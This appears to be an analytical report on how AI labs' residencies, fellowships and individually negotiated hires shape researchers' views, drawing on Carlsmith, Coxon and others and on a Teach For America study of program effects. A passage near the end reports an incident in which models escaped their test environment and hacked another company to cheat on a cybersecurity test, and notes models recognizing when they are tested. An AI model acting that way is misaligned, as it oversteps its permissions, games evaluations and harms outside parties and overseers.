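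Known researchers can also shape the job itself. Yi Tay, who works on reasoning in AI models, returned to Google DeepMind while living in Singapore. In *2025 introspections* (Tay, 2025), he described working nights with colleagues in California, New York and sometimes London. He and a colleague had often discussed starting a team in Singapore, even before he came back, and after a year of hands-on research he was building one. If an OpenAI resident had asked in 2024 to work nights from Singapore and later lead a team there, OpenAI would probably have refused.

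Freedom to publish may matter more than location to someone whose job is to find problems. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he told colleagues he was frustrated that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. A researcher who relies on a company's current openness rather than a specific promise could face the same problem if the policy changes.

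### What every new employee goes through

A negotiated hire still goes through some of the same steps as other hires. All candidates at Anthropic have a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, wrote that candidates had to say what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

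Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission, which "cannot be bought". A year later, he had reportedly begun to worry that Anthropic's newer employees were joining for the money. Critics pointed out that Anthropic itself pays the most, as The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reported. The interview question probably catches few people who are mainly after money, since a candidate can guess the right answer. But new employees do learn from it, before they start, what the company would like them to believe about their own motives.

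Little is public about a direct hire's first week, but Anthropic's efforts to shape its staff continue long after it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, Amodei spends that share of his time on company culture and gives a biweekly talk called a "vision quest". Individual hires therefore hear the same account of the company's purpose as everyone else. If the talk takes place every two weeks, they will have heard about 13 of them after six months.

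A direct hire on a safety team may also join colleagues who already know one another. When Anthropic advertised for someone to run its Fellows Program, it said that this and similar programs had recently supplied a majority of new hires to its Alignment Science team. Many of these hires would have shared offices, mentors or friends in Berkeley before the direct hire's first day. Tay, by contrast, was rejoining old friends and collaborators.

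### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The most detailed account of a negotiated hire is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move two weeks before he started. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose concerns include AI risk, where he led a team that studied when advanced AI might arrive and how badly it could go. At Anthropic, he was going to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", which sets out how the model should think and behave.

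Carlsmith thought his background suited him unusually well to this work. He also wanted to see firsthand the pressures on AI companies that he had been writing about, and he expected to learn a lot even if he later left. He wasn't sure Anthropic was the best place for him.

Carlsmith had some sympathy with the argument that the job itself was unimportant. On this view, the greatest danger may come from AIs that ignore their specification, in which case a better specification won't help much. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write but hard to get an AI to follow. He replied that a model could also cause a disaster by doing exactly what it was told, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally, and that the specification could affect other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power.

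He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any of them, including Anthropic, to build it yet. The only serious justification he saw for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

He also answered several objections to working there, including that Anthropic might do more harm than good by intensifying the race between companies. Carlsmith thought it probably did more good, because a developer can study its own most advanced models, share what it finds and support the right regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he admitted that this comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was wary of counting on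 the company to do good if that would cripple its business. He also believed his own work could be worthwhile even if the company did net harm.

Some people argue that anyone worried about AI should try to slow the companies down from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but he didn't want to rely on it alone, since a pause is most useful if somebody also learns how to make AI safe. His answer was weaker on the objection that Anthropic was already hiring too many safety researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticize the company. He accepted that he would add to this problem but thought his particular job was worth it.

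Carlsmith expected employment to put pressure on his judgment. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they easily absorb the beliefs of those around them, and he thought Anthropic might be something of an echo chamber. A salary or stock could also make him less willing to push for anything that would hurt the company's business. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that gave him good reason to change them.

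He had several safeguards:

- Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. On everything else he could write freely in his own name, though he would keep its communications staff informally updated about his plans for writing on AI.
- He had already published many of his main views on AI.
- He planned to keep in touch with people who saw AI differently.
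- He would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see the stock lose its value.
- If he found that he could not write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to go.

Only the publishing agreement commits anyone besides Carlsmith. Most of the other commitments depend on his noticing that something has gone wrong, and he feared the job might affect his ability to notice. The agreement also leaves out a subject outsiders would most like to hear him discuss. If he came to think Claude's specification was dangerous, he could discuss the general problem freely, but he would need permission to explain what he had seen at work.

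His published views are probably the best safeguard, because a reader in 2028 could compare his estimate of the danger with the one he gave in 2025. If the estimate had fallen, the reader would still have to work out whether he had learned something reassuring or had got used to working there.

Carlsmith showed the post to communications staff at both organizations before he published it, and said he was speaking only for himself. It is not public whether either asked for changes, and he may have written more carefully because he knew who would read it. Still, the published version includes his view that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment.

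A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept stock when he might lose a huge sum by concluding that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but that he planned to take the stock for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. He cared about what he could donate, his own security and helping his family. Another Anthropic employee said that colleagues and a secure, high-status job put far more pressure on their judgment than the share price did. That may be true, but as someone pointed out in reply, people don't notice everything that influences them.

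### Other researchers who joined, stayed or left

Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 to become Head of Preparedness. Like Carlsmith, he sounded worried as he took the job. The technology site VKTR quoted him on the risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and the lack of time to prevent it. He did not explain in the quoted statement why he thought OpenAI was the right place to work on the problem.

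When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's main priorities "for quite some time". His prominent position and the computing power promised to his team were not enough to settle the disagreement in his favor. His reputation was more useful when he left, since he went on to lead safety research at Anthropic, a competitor.

Mrinank Sharma, another safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted his remark about constant pressures "to set aside what matters most". Sharma later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye and had not expected so many people to read it. His case shows that a safety researcher there could become unhappy, but because it is uncertain how Anthropic recruited him, it doesn't show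 that direct hires are more likely to say so.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September, was probably recruited individually, because he was an experienced hire from a competitor. He had researched model training rather than safety for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced that neither company was acting responsibly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed nobody else would be as responsible.

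Coxon and Carlsmith both think the technology could kill everyone and that competition pushes companies toward dangerous choices. But Carlsmith thinks a person can do enough good inside such a company to justify working there, while Coxon urged researchers not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on his resignation, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later. He also thought colleagues' fears of OpenAI and China were sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead.

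Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of what he said and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority. Both are on Anthropic's list of mentors, so fellows may well hear these fears from the people who help decide whether to hire them. If Marks is right, long employment does not generally make people less worried about AI, though the senior staff may have been the most worried when they joined. Long employment could still make people more comfortable with building AI.

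### The Anthropic Residency as a hybrid

Anthropic's older advertisement, *Resident*, offered a residency of 6 to 12 months to people from other fields who wanted to become machine learning researchers. The residency it opened in autumn 2026 is for people with established careers and combines features of fellowships and negotiated hiring.

The start date and length (six weeks to six months) are flexible, as they might be in a negotiated job. Anthropic pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. As in a fellowship, each resident gets an assigned mentor, regular one-on-one guidance, talks, time for self-study and a computing budget. The company prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices but allows remote work, especially for shorter stays.

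The flexible terms mostly concern the resident's schedule. Since Anthropic's researchers outline the problems, a professor who wants to study a different question may have to negotiate that separately, if that is possible at all. Carlsmith negotiated over what he could publish, which matters more for independence than a convenient start date.

Residents may nonetheless find it easier to leave than permanent hires do. Anthropic quotes their pay as a yearly rate and does not mention stock. A professor on six weeks' leave who decides that the whole enterprise is reckless can finish the placement and go back to teaching. A founder who has sold a company may not need the money. The residency is meant for people who want to move into the field, so the resident with the most to lose is probably an engineer who has quit a good job and hopes for a permanent one.

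### Six ways in, compared

The table scores each arrangement on the six pairs of tactics. The negotiated hire is a typical case inferred from how such jobs work, and individual contracts will differ. The predictions give the known pairs equal weight, which is a simplification.

| | Google residency | OpenAI Residency, 2024 | Anthropic Residency | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Typical negotiated hire |
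|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective / individual | Collective, then individual | Individual | Individual | Collective start | Collective start | Individual |
| Formal / informal | Formal, then informal | Informal | Mostly informal | Mostly informal | Unknown | Mostly informal |
| Sequential / random | Sequential, then random | Mostly sequential | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably random |
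| Fixed / variable | Fixed term, unclear route to a job | Fixed | Fixed term, job uncertain | Fixed term, job uncertain | Fixed | Variable |
| Serial / disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial | Depends on the role |
| Investiture / divestiture | Unknown | Mixed | Mostly investiture | Mixed | Unknown | Investiture |
| **Van Maanen and Schein predict** | Custodial at first, then mixed | Mixed | Leaning innovative | Leaning custodial | Leaning custodial | Leaning innovative |
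| **Jones predicts** | Custodial at first, then mixed | Mixed | Leaning custodial | Leaning custodial | Custodial | Leaning innovative |

Both theories favor the obvious conclusion that negotiated hires are more likely to question their role, but they disagree about what could lead a hire to accept it unchanged. For Van Maanen and Schein it would be the open timetable, and for Jones the warm welcome. Carlsmith's job suited him unusually well, and on Jones's account that fit was the part of the arrangement most likely to make him accept the role as he found it.

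The theories differ more on the Anthropic Residency, because they conflict on both its known end date and its respectful welcome. They are mostly consistent on the two fellowships, because fellows start together and learn from people who already do the work.

### Whether negotiated hires keep more independence

Negotiated hires have the most bargaining power before they sign. Carlsmith could ask for publishing terms because Anthropic wanted him and he already had a good job. After a year, he would have new colleagues, unvested stock and perhaps no job to return to, which might make it harder to ask for broader terms. A fellow's bargaining power tends to grow over the same period, since a successful paper can bring offers from elsewhere.

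Stock makes disagreement more expensive, but it doesn't always keep people quiet. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his stock there would have vested. He still had OpenAI stock, which may have made the loss easier to bear. His resignation also doesn't show how many people in his position decided to wait, since anyone who did would have had little reason to announce it.

Reputation is a different kind of protection, which fellows without a following lack. Journalists will call a well-known researcher who resigns, and other employers will make offers. But outsiders may also think a company can't be so reckless if a famous critic is willing to work there, a problem that doesn't arise with little-known fellows. Carlsmith recognized this and wrote partly to make clear how limited his endorsement was.

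In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Nolan reported. A direct hire who starts alone and has doubts could find allies among them, but it may take a few months to learn which colleagues are safe to approach. During that time, the newcomer is already forming an opinion of the company. Fellows meet others in the same position during the first week.

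Negotiated hires probably have more freedom to speak and to leave. The case that the company influences their beliefs less is much weaker. Carlsmith, who had thought about this danger more carefully than most, did not assume he would be immune to it.

Much of the contrast may also disappear when a fellow accepts a permanent job. The former fellow presumably gets stock too, attends the same meetings and talks, and may start to depend on the salary. They might still have a friend from the cohort to complain to, which a direct hire would lack. But the direct hire may have a written agreement about what they can publish, and a former fellow who didn't think to ask for one might not see its value until they find something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

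## What participants say changed in their views

Former residents and scholars have talked publicly about learning to work faster, asking better research questions and changing careers, but they have said very little about whether the programs changed their views of AI. Web searches found no one who said that taking part had made them more or less worried about an AI catastrophe, even among Anthropic's fellows, who are probably the participants most likely to have thought about it.

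### Rougher and faster experiments

In OpenAI's posted recording of its 2024 information session, Andrin answered an open question from Hehir by naming scrappiness as his biggest change. He said that code at OpenAI often breaks because many people change the same software at once, and that a newcomer can easily stay stuck for days or weeks. He advised finding whoever made the change, asking a language model for help, or switching to a problem you can solve. None of this had been obvious to him when he joined.

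Colin Raffel, who joined the first class of the Google Brain Residency after finishing a doctorate, described a similar change on his website in 2017. As a student, he had spent a lot of time tuning code to get the most out of a single GPU. At Google he could run experiments on dozens or even hundreds of them, which left more room to try different ideas. For better or worse, he said, he could also be "a bit more careless" about preparing each experiment.

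The two accounts come from different companies about seven years apart. Andrin credited OpenAI's culture, but Raffel's explanation, that researchers had plenty of computing power, probably applies to OpenAI too. A researcher who moved from a university to any well-equipped laboratory might change similarly.

Ryan Dahl, a software engineer in Raffel's class, had access to the same chips and drew almost the opposite lesson. His model for sharpening low-resolution photographs took days to train, and he tried hundreds of configurations. He concluded that adding machines helped less than he would have liked, and suspected that researchers with few machines would have to design better models. Raffel was comparing Google with a university laboratory, while Dahl was comparing machine learning with ordinary software, where a programmer can often see the effect of a change at once.

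What OpenAI's newcomers had to learn also depended on what they had done before. Eastman, the mathematician, found the research familiar and compared the residency to graduate school with more support, but he had to go back to the software engineering he had learned as an undergraduate. Kim came from software startups, and for her the research was unfamiliar. In the discussion that OpenAI posted, she said that it is much harder to predict how long research will take than engineering, and that a researcher has to learn when to stop pushing on an idea.

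Meta's residents also mostly reported new skills. At least six of the 14 residents Meta AI interviewed in 2022 named something they had learned about doing research. Jude Fernandes, for example, had felt lost with open-ended questions and said mentors and collaborators had provided tools for handling them. Karmesh Yadav learned to run large experiments and to manage several projects without losing focus.

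These changes are unsurprising, since the programs exist to teach people to do research. They are also compatible with almost any opinion of AI. Even someone who wants to stop the development of powerful models would benefit from knowing when to abandon a failing experiment.

### What counts as good research

Jonathan Ward, a former Scholar and Fellow at OpenAI, said the experience had helped develop "a research taste", a sense of which questions are worth the time. In its 2021 announcement of the residency, OpenAI quoted Ward crediting a mentor, the company's tools and its wider community.

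Taste of this kind can be a skill or a shared preference. A newcomer may learn that a certain test cannot distinguish a model that lies from one that doesn't know the answer, which would be useful to know at any laboratory. They may also learn that their colleagues don't care how companies decide to release models, and come to find the subject dull. Both would probably feel like better taste to the newcomer. Ward's brief comment does not show which kind it describes.

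Andrin said the problems at OpenAI had changed a lot between his arrival in 2023 and the summer of 2024, and that he had not appreciated how flexible a researcher needed to be about direction. He also thought that big AI companies differ from universities in the questions they ask and the results that convince them, partly because new questions appear as models get larger. This is a sensible lesson, because a year spent fixing a weakness in a small model may be wasted if the weakness disappears in a model ten times bigger.

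Flexibility has a drawback for anyone who wants independent researchers, because a person who readily moves to whatever seems most important may drop a safety question when colleagues lose interest in it. Andrin didn't describe doing this, and he was talking about having the greatest impact rather than pleasing a manager. But managers at a company have a good deal of influence over what seems important.

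Ajay Prasadh Viswanathan, who joined the Cambridge branch of Microsoft's 2018 residency, openly adopted the views of a supervisor, Andrew Fitzgibbon. Asked for advice to incoming residents in an interview in Microsoft's *AI Residency*, Viswanathan repeated three things learned from Fitzgibbon. Residents should know the basics very well, pay attention to every part of what they build, and aim for real impact, such as someone reusing their code, citing their result or buying their product.

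Viswanathan's own experience gave some support to the advice about basics, since trouble with a complicated paper had usually come from one simple idea in it. In the interview, Viswanathan gives no similar reason for the view that research should be useful to someone from the beginning. That view is partly a judgment about what research is for, and a year of experiments can't easily confirm or refute it. Viswanathan then passed this view on to the next group of residents.

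After entering machine learning, Dahl thought its code was badly organized, with too few automatic checks during training. He also thought researchers hid their failures when they wrote papers, because conferences rewarded high accuracy. He wanted a conference that would accept blog posts and require working code. He published a list of his own failures, including an attempt to teach a neural network to spot prime numbers. The network learned only obvious patterns, such as that a number ending in zero isn't prime.

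In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, this is content innovation, because Dahl wanted to change how people do research without questioning its purpose. Starting in a cohort had not made him accept the methods he found. But he was an experienced engineer with his own standards, and he was criticizing the whole field rather than Google in particular.

### Career plans

When Raffel began the residency, he still planned to do a postdoc, a temporary research job that often follows a doctorate. By the end of the year, he had decided to stay at Google as a research scientist. He still liked the idea of a postdoc because it would combine advice from a senior researcher with the chance to mentor others. But the Google job offered both, along with the freedom to choose his subject and publish the results, and far more computing power.

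His plan changed much more than his preferences. He had wanted to do basic research among people he could learn from, and he discovered that a company would pay him to do it. He had worked mainly on models for sequences such as music, but was now joining a group under Ian Goodfellow to work largely on security, including training models to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

Andrin's change of plan was bigger. He had spent several years at hedge funds, and thought that without OpenAI he would probably have stayed in finance or gone into academic mathematics. By 2024 he had concluded that AI was the future. He said that, knowing what he now knew, he would want to work on it even if he had not joined OpenAI. He suggested education, health care, or policy research on making sure the technology reaches people safely and fairly, all areas he thought got too little attention.

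Andrin's answer is more independent than one might expect from a recruiting event. He had become attached to AI as a field, and he named useful work he could do without his employer. He had already been interested enough in AI to apply for a residency, so the program probably strengthened an existing interest.

Kim changed her plans before she entered the Scholars program. She was working at a startup and living with several OpenAI researchers around the time the company published GPT-2, an early language model. They suggested that she look at language models as a business idea. She became interested in artificial general intelligence instead, started studying on her own and joined OpenAI as a Scholar in 2021. OpenAI employees had influenced her as housemates, and she already wanted to work on the technology when she started the program.

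Christine McLeavey, an OpenAI Scholar and Fellow in 2018, had also chosen her direction before she arrived. She had spent a year taking online courses and said OpenAI's support had given her the confidence to go into AI full-time. Most of Meta's residents were heading for doctorates, as the company had expected when it recruited them. One exception was Isabelle Hu, who was leaving to work as a machine learning scientist at a biotech company.

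### Opinions of the company

Participants who discussed their sponsor mostly liked it. Raffel realized how much a laboratory's leaders shape its culture, and he described Google Brain's senior staff as approachable and keen to share their work. Kim called OpenAI the most collaborative place she had worked. Andrin found a stronger sense of mission there than in finance, and said his colleagues sincerely believed in their work.

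Eastman said that one of his favorite things about OpenAI was how objective its judgments of performance felt. He was in the half of his cohort that stayed, and a resident the same managers had turned down might have described their judgment differently. He also said that researchers posted graphs of failed experiments in the company's internal messages more often than graphs of successful ones. This is easier to believe because it is a specific observation about other people's behavior, and his own success gave him no obvious reason to get it wrong.

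Antognini, from Google's second cohort, came closest to complaining. He valued what he had learned but grew tired of how the company handled his exit. That grievance is about employment and doesn't show whether he had become more critical of Google's approach to AI.

The best-known recent critics seem not to have come through residencies or fellowships. There is no sign that Coxon or Sharma, who both resigned from Anthropic in 2026, had been a resident or fellow at any of these companies. The same is true of a safety employee who had recently left OpenAI and who argued in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) that a culture focused on rapid development made failures more likely.

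Andrin had learned to admire a workplace that moved fast and accepted that things would break, while the former employee thought much the same approach had become too dangerous. They could both be right, because a broken experiment usually sets work back a few days, while a mistake in deploying a powerful model could do much more harm. But a resident who has spent six months learning to press on without fully understanding a problem may find it hard to tell when to stop.

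### Beliefs about AI itself

Andrin has come closer than any other OpenAI resident to reporting a changed belief about AI, when he remarked that it is the future. He did not say how soon he expected AI to transform the world or how dangerous he thought it was. He had thought about harm, since he commented on distributing AI safely, but the comment does not show whether he thought about it more than before.

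Dahl wrote that he was still optimistic that machine learning would transform nearly every industry and eventually improve everyone's life. But the residency made him more sober about the tools available in 2017. He found models very hard to build and debug, partly because he was inexperienced, and thought image-generation systems barely worked.

Meta's interviews contain two other statements about AI, but neither describes a change in views. Zeyu Liu reported experiments showing that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was far from reaching its limits, but did not say what result the team had expected. Fernandes, who had worked on toxic content and fairness, felt it was urgent to prevent AI systems from harming people as the systems spread, but did not say when that feeling began. It could have led Fernandes to choose the work.

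In the interviews and posts from these earlier programs, nobody reported a new estimate of the risk of human extinction or a change of mind about whether it is right to work for a company that builds powerful AI. The early dates partly explain this. Google's and Microsoft's residents were describing programs that taught machine learning, and their readers mainly wanted to know what a resident did all day.

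The gap in evidence is more important for the Anthropic Fellows Program, because Anthropic asks for applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risks. Three web searches for fellows' reflections, their forum posts and accounts of declined offers found no first-person statement about changed views from any of the more than 200 participants. The searches did not cover podcasts, X or LinkedIn, where people often announce a new job or explain why they turned one down. Anthropic includes a recommendation from Jan Leike in its latest invitation to applicants but does not quote any fellows.

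A search also found neither the names of the first OpenAI Safety Fellows nor any statements by them. This is less surprising, because the fellowship does not finish until February 2027, and fellows have good reasons to save any reflections until their projects are done.

Fellows' views may change even if they don't write about it. They write research papers, and a paper about jailbreaks has no section on whether they have come to trust Anthropic. A fellow who becomes slightly less worried over four months may not notice, or may not think anyone would want to read about it. A fellow who becomes much more worried has a stronger reason to write, but may be reluctant to do so while applying for jobs with their mentor's friends.

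Even researchers who review their decisions in public can be slow to judge the company they joined. One who had moved from Redwood Research to Anthropic, apparently not as a fellow, posted a short assessment after about a year. The researcher had come to think that successful research depends mainly on good core ideas, and blamed a low output partly on not finding projects with such ideas. The researcher wanted to spend another two to four months on projects that would be hard to do elsewhere before reconsidering whether to stay at Anthropic and writing up a view.

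### Who was speaking, and to whom

| Speaker | Program | Setting | Employer at the time | Main change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Raffel | Google, first class | Own website, 2017 | Google | Gave up plan for a postdoc |
| Ryan Dahl | Google, first class | Own website, 2017 | Google, or just leaving | More sober about current tools |
| Joe Antognini | Google, second cohort | Own account | Leaving, or had left | Gained skills, tired of how Google handled his exit |
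| Ajay Prasadh Viswanathan | Microsoft, 2018 program | Company interview | Microsoft | Wider sense of what is possible |
| Jonathan Ward | OpenAI Scholar and Fellow | Company announcement, 2021 | About to rejoin OpenAI | Research taste |
| Christine McLeavey | OpenAI Scholar and Fellow, 2018 | Company announcement, 2021 | OpenAI | Confidence |
| Fourteen residents | Meta, 2021–22 | Company blog, 2022 | Meta, as residents | Mostly research skills |
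| Christina Kim | OpenAI Scholar, 2021 | OpenAI forum event, 2024 | OpenAI | Managing uncertain research |
| Brydon Eastman | OpenAI resident, 2022 or later | OpenAI forum event, 2024 | OpenAI | Relearned software engineering |
| Hart Andrin | OpenAI resident, 2023 | Information session, 2024 | OpenAI | Scrappiness, commitment to AI |

Only the Google residents gave their accounts outside a company's own event or publication. They were also the only ones to make criticisms. Dahl criticized the field, and Antognini criticized the way he left. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies choose positive speakers and those speakers are careful about what they say.

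The audience at OpenAI's forum events wanted to know how to get into the residency, and the speakers gave advice about coding, courses and portfolios. A resident who had spent half the year worrying about the company's strategy would have had little opportunity to mention it. OpenAI also presumably would not have invited residents it had let go to speak.

The company's older pages about its Fellows have the same limitation. OpenAI (2019) wrote that all six Fellows in its second class had gone from beginners in machine learning to core contributors in six months, and that it had hired all of them. Its page on the first class, from summer 2018, includes first-person notes, but they are about the projects. Yilun Du, for instance, wrote about training a type of model that is hard to keep stable. People who were about to start work at the company, or hoped to, were unlikely to express doubts about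 it on such a page.

The first Scholars may have left a better record of how their views changed. When OpenAI introduced the eight of them in 2018, it said they were blogging every week about their progress. Weekly posts can record confusion that a person who has since succeeded may later remember as shorter or more useful than it was. McLeavey, for example, looked back on the 2018 program in 2021, after becoming a manager. But the early posts that OpenAI listed were about technical subjects such as classifying sounds, and the scholars knew that their mentors could read them.

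Hopes for the future can also affect what people say as they leave a program. Ishita Mediratta, a resident at Meta, planned to apply to doctoral programs and wanted to keep working with her Meta mentor. On the company's blog, she called the residency a great learning experience. She may well have meant it, but it would have been unwise for her to criticize the program there.

OpenAI also had legal means of keeping former employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the company's exit agreement in a passage Willison reproduced on his website. The agreement banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life and from admitting the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

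Former employees who signed the contract did not necessarily have something to hide. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now* quoted Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had left on good terms and had signed about a year earlier solely to keep his equity. But someone who leaves on good terms can later learn something troubling and still be bound by the contract.

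The secrecy made other people's silence hard to interpret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from that period, proposed that former employees who were free to speak say so publicly, so that readers could see who might still be bound. It is unclear whether residents who left after six months had to sign the same agreement. They were employees, but they may have had no vested equity to lose.

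A ban on criticism still allows praise, so public statements are more favorable than what participants think. The bias is probably much weaker for statements about working habits. Andrin had little to gain by inventing trouble with broken code, and Raffel admitted that his first project at Google worked only on a toy problem. On a standard speech test, his method got about 30% of the sounds wrong, compared with about 17% for the best systems. His willingness to publish that result makes it more believable that he enjoyed the year, as he says.

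### Evidence seen inside, or colleagues' opinions

Most of the public statements are too short to show whether a participant's view changed because of something they saw or because of the people around them.

Raffel's account is an exception. He thought that researchers at Google Brain had unusual freedom, and he recalled that a fellow resident who had just written a paper on chemistry asked which other machine learning laboratory would have let him. This was a colleague's opinion, but it referred to a paper that anyone could look up, and Raffel could compare it with his own year of choosing projects. He was less able to judge whether other laboratories gave their researchers as much freedom, and he said only that he did not know of one that did.

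Dahl's doubts about the technology of the time also rested on what he had seen. He had built image models that failed, and that evidence did not depend on what the people around him thought. Most of his colleagues were presumably enthusiastic, which makes his conclusion look more like his own.

It is much harder to tell where Andrin's belief that AI is the future came from. By the time he described it, he had spent 15 months near research that the public couldn't see, among people who believed deeply in the company's mission and whose energy he called "infectious". An impressive unreleased model or his colleagues' enthusiasm could have persuaded him, and he may not know how much each contributed.

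Coxon, included here only for comparison, has given a fuller explanation. In an interview for TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he resigned because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His evidence for the acceleration was recent progress in mathematics, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. On control, he pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

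Outsiders could read about both events, so Coxon did not need inside knowledge to reach his conclusions. But his work gave him more direct experience of a related problem. He told Axios that models recognizing when they are being tested had become an ordinary part of working with them. A researcher who sees this every day may take it more seriously than someone who has only read about it.

Coxon also said that many of his colleagues shared his view of the danger but had resigned themselves to the race, a response he rejected. If he had absorbed their beliefs, he would probably have stayed.

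He also described another kind of change, which neither new evidence nor other people's opinions fully explains. He told TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing might go wrong. A fellow could similarly arrive believing that there is a 10% chance of disaster and leave with the same estimate, but now find it frightening. The estimate could also become familiar enough to ignore.

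Newcomers may hear more about catastrophic risk at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Coxon said that staff at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its employees leaked more. Andrin and Eastman may have said little about catastrophic risk because the people around them rarely discussed it in detail. Anthropic's fellows mostly work outside the company's offices, but they may still hear such fears from mentors like Hubinger and Marks. If a fellow became more frightened after working with one of them, the cause could be an experiment or the mentor.

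## Separating the effect of a program from the effect of selection

Fellows who took jobs at the sponsoring company may think well of it only because fellows who already thought well of it were more likely to take jobs there. This selection effect can be large even if the program changes nobody's opinion.

### How selection alone can produce agreement

In a hypothetical cohort of 40 fellows, 20 are favorable to working at the company at entry and 20 are doubtful, and nobody changes their mind during the program. At the end, 11 favorable fellows and 3 doubtful ones take permanent jobs. The conversion rate is 35% (14 of 40), about what Anthropic reports. Favorable fellows make up 50% of the cohort but 79% of those hired (11 of 14).

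The share of favorable fellows rises because 55% of them joined the company, but only 15% of the doubtful ones did. This could happen even if the company didn't prefer favorable fellows, since the doubtful ones may have turned down offers. A survey of all the alumni would show that 79% of those who joined were favorable, compared with 35% (9 of 26) of those who didn't, a gap of 44 percentage points.

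The company could also end up with exactly the same staff if some fellows did change their minds:

| During the program | Favorable at the end | Favorable fellows hired | Doubtful fellows hired | Favorable share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 20 of 40 | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| Six doubtful fellows become favorable | 26 of 40 | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| Six favorable fellows become doubtful | 14 of 40 | 11 | 3 | 79% |

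In the last row, the program has made the cohort more critical of the company, but most of the people hired still approve of the company.

Asking all 40 fellows the same questions at the beginning and end would distinguish these cases, but it would not show why anyone changed. A fellow who became more worried about AI between January and May might have reacted to news that would have worried them just as much in their old job. To isolate the program's effect, a researcher also needs a group of similar people who did not take part. Rejected applicants as a whole are a poor choice, because the company may have rejected them for reasons related to their opinions.

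### Applicants just above and just below a cutoff

Teach For America, which places college graduates in low-income American schools for two years, gave researchers a better comparison group. In 2007 it began using a cutoff score to choose among finalists. A finalist who scores just above the cutoff is probably very similar to one who scores just below it, especially because neither applicants nor interviewers knew the cutoff. If the two groups hold different beliefs years later, the program is the most likely reason. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

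*When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) used it to test whether teaching in these schools changed how people explained poverty and racial inequality. More than 32,000 applicants started the survey, which ran from October 2015 to March 2016. The main analysis covered applicants to the 2007 to 2013 cohorts. Of those, 27.1% of participants and 17.9% of the other finalists completed the survey. This gap could have biased the results, but near the cutoff, neither response rates nor any of 13 background characteristics, such as age and college grades, differed significantly.

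On scales from 0 to 100, taking part in the program lowered support for the American political system by 10.4 points and racial resentment by 12.6 points. It raised the tendency to blame poverty on unfair conditions, and to favor government help, by 9.3 points. These are averages for people who had finished the program between six months and seven years earlier, so the changes seem to have lasted.

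The cutoff did not fully determine who took part, because Teach For America took a second look at borderline cases and some people it admitted declined. Scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only 24.9 percentage points, so it did not affect whether most people near it took part. To estimate the effect on those whose participation depended on the cutoff, Mo and Conn divided the raw difference in beliefs by the difference in participation. For racial resentment, a raw difference of about 3 points divided by 0.249 would give their estimate of 12.6. The method does not show how the program affected applicants with very high scores.

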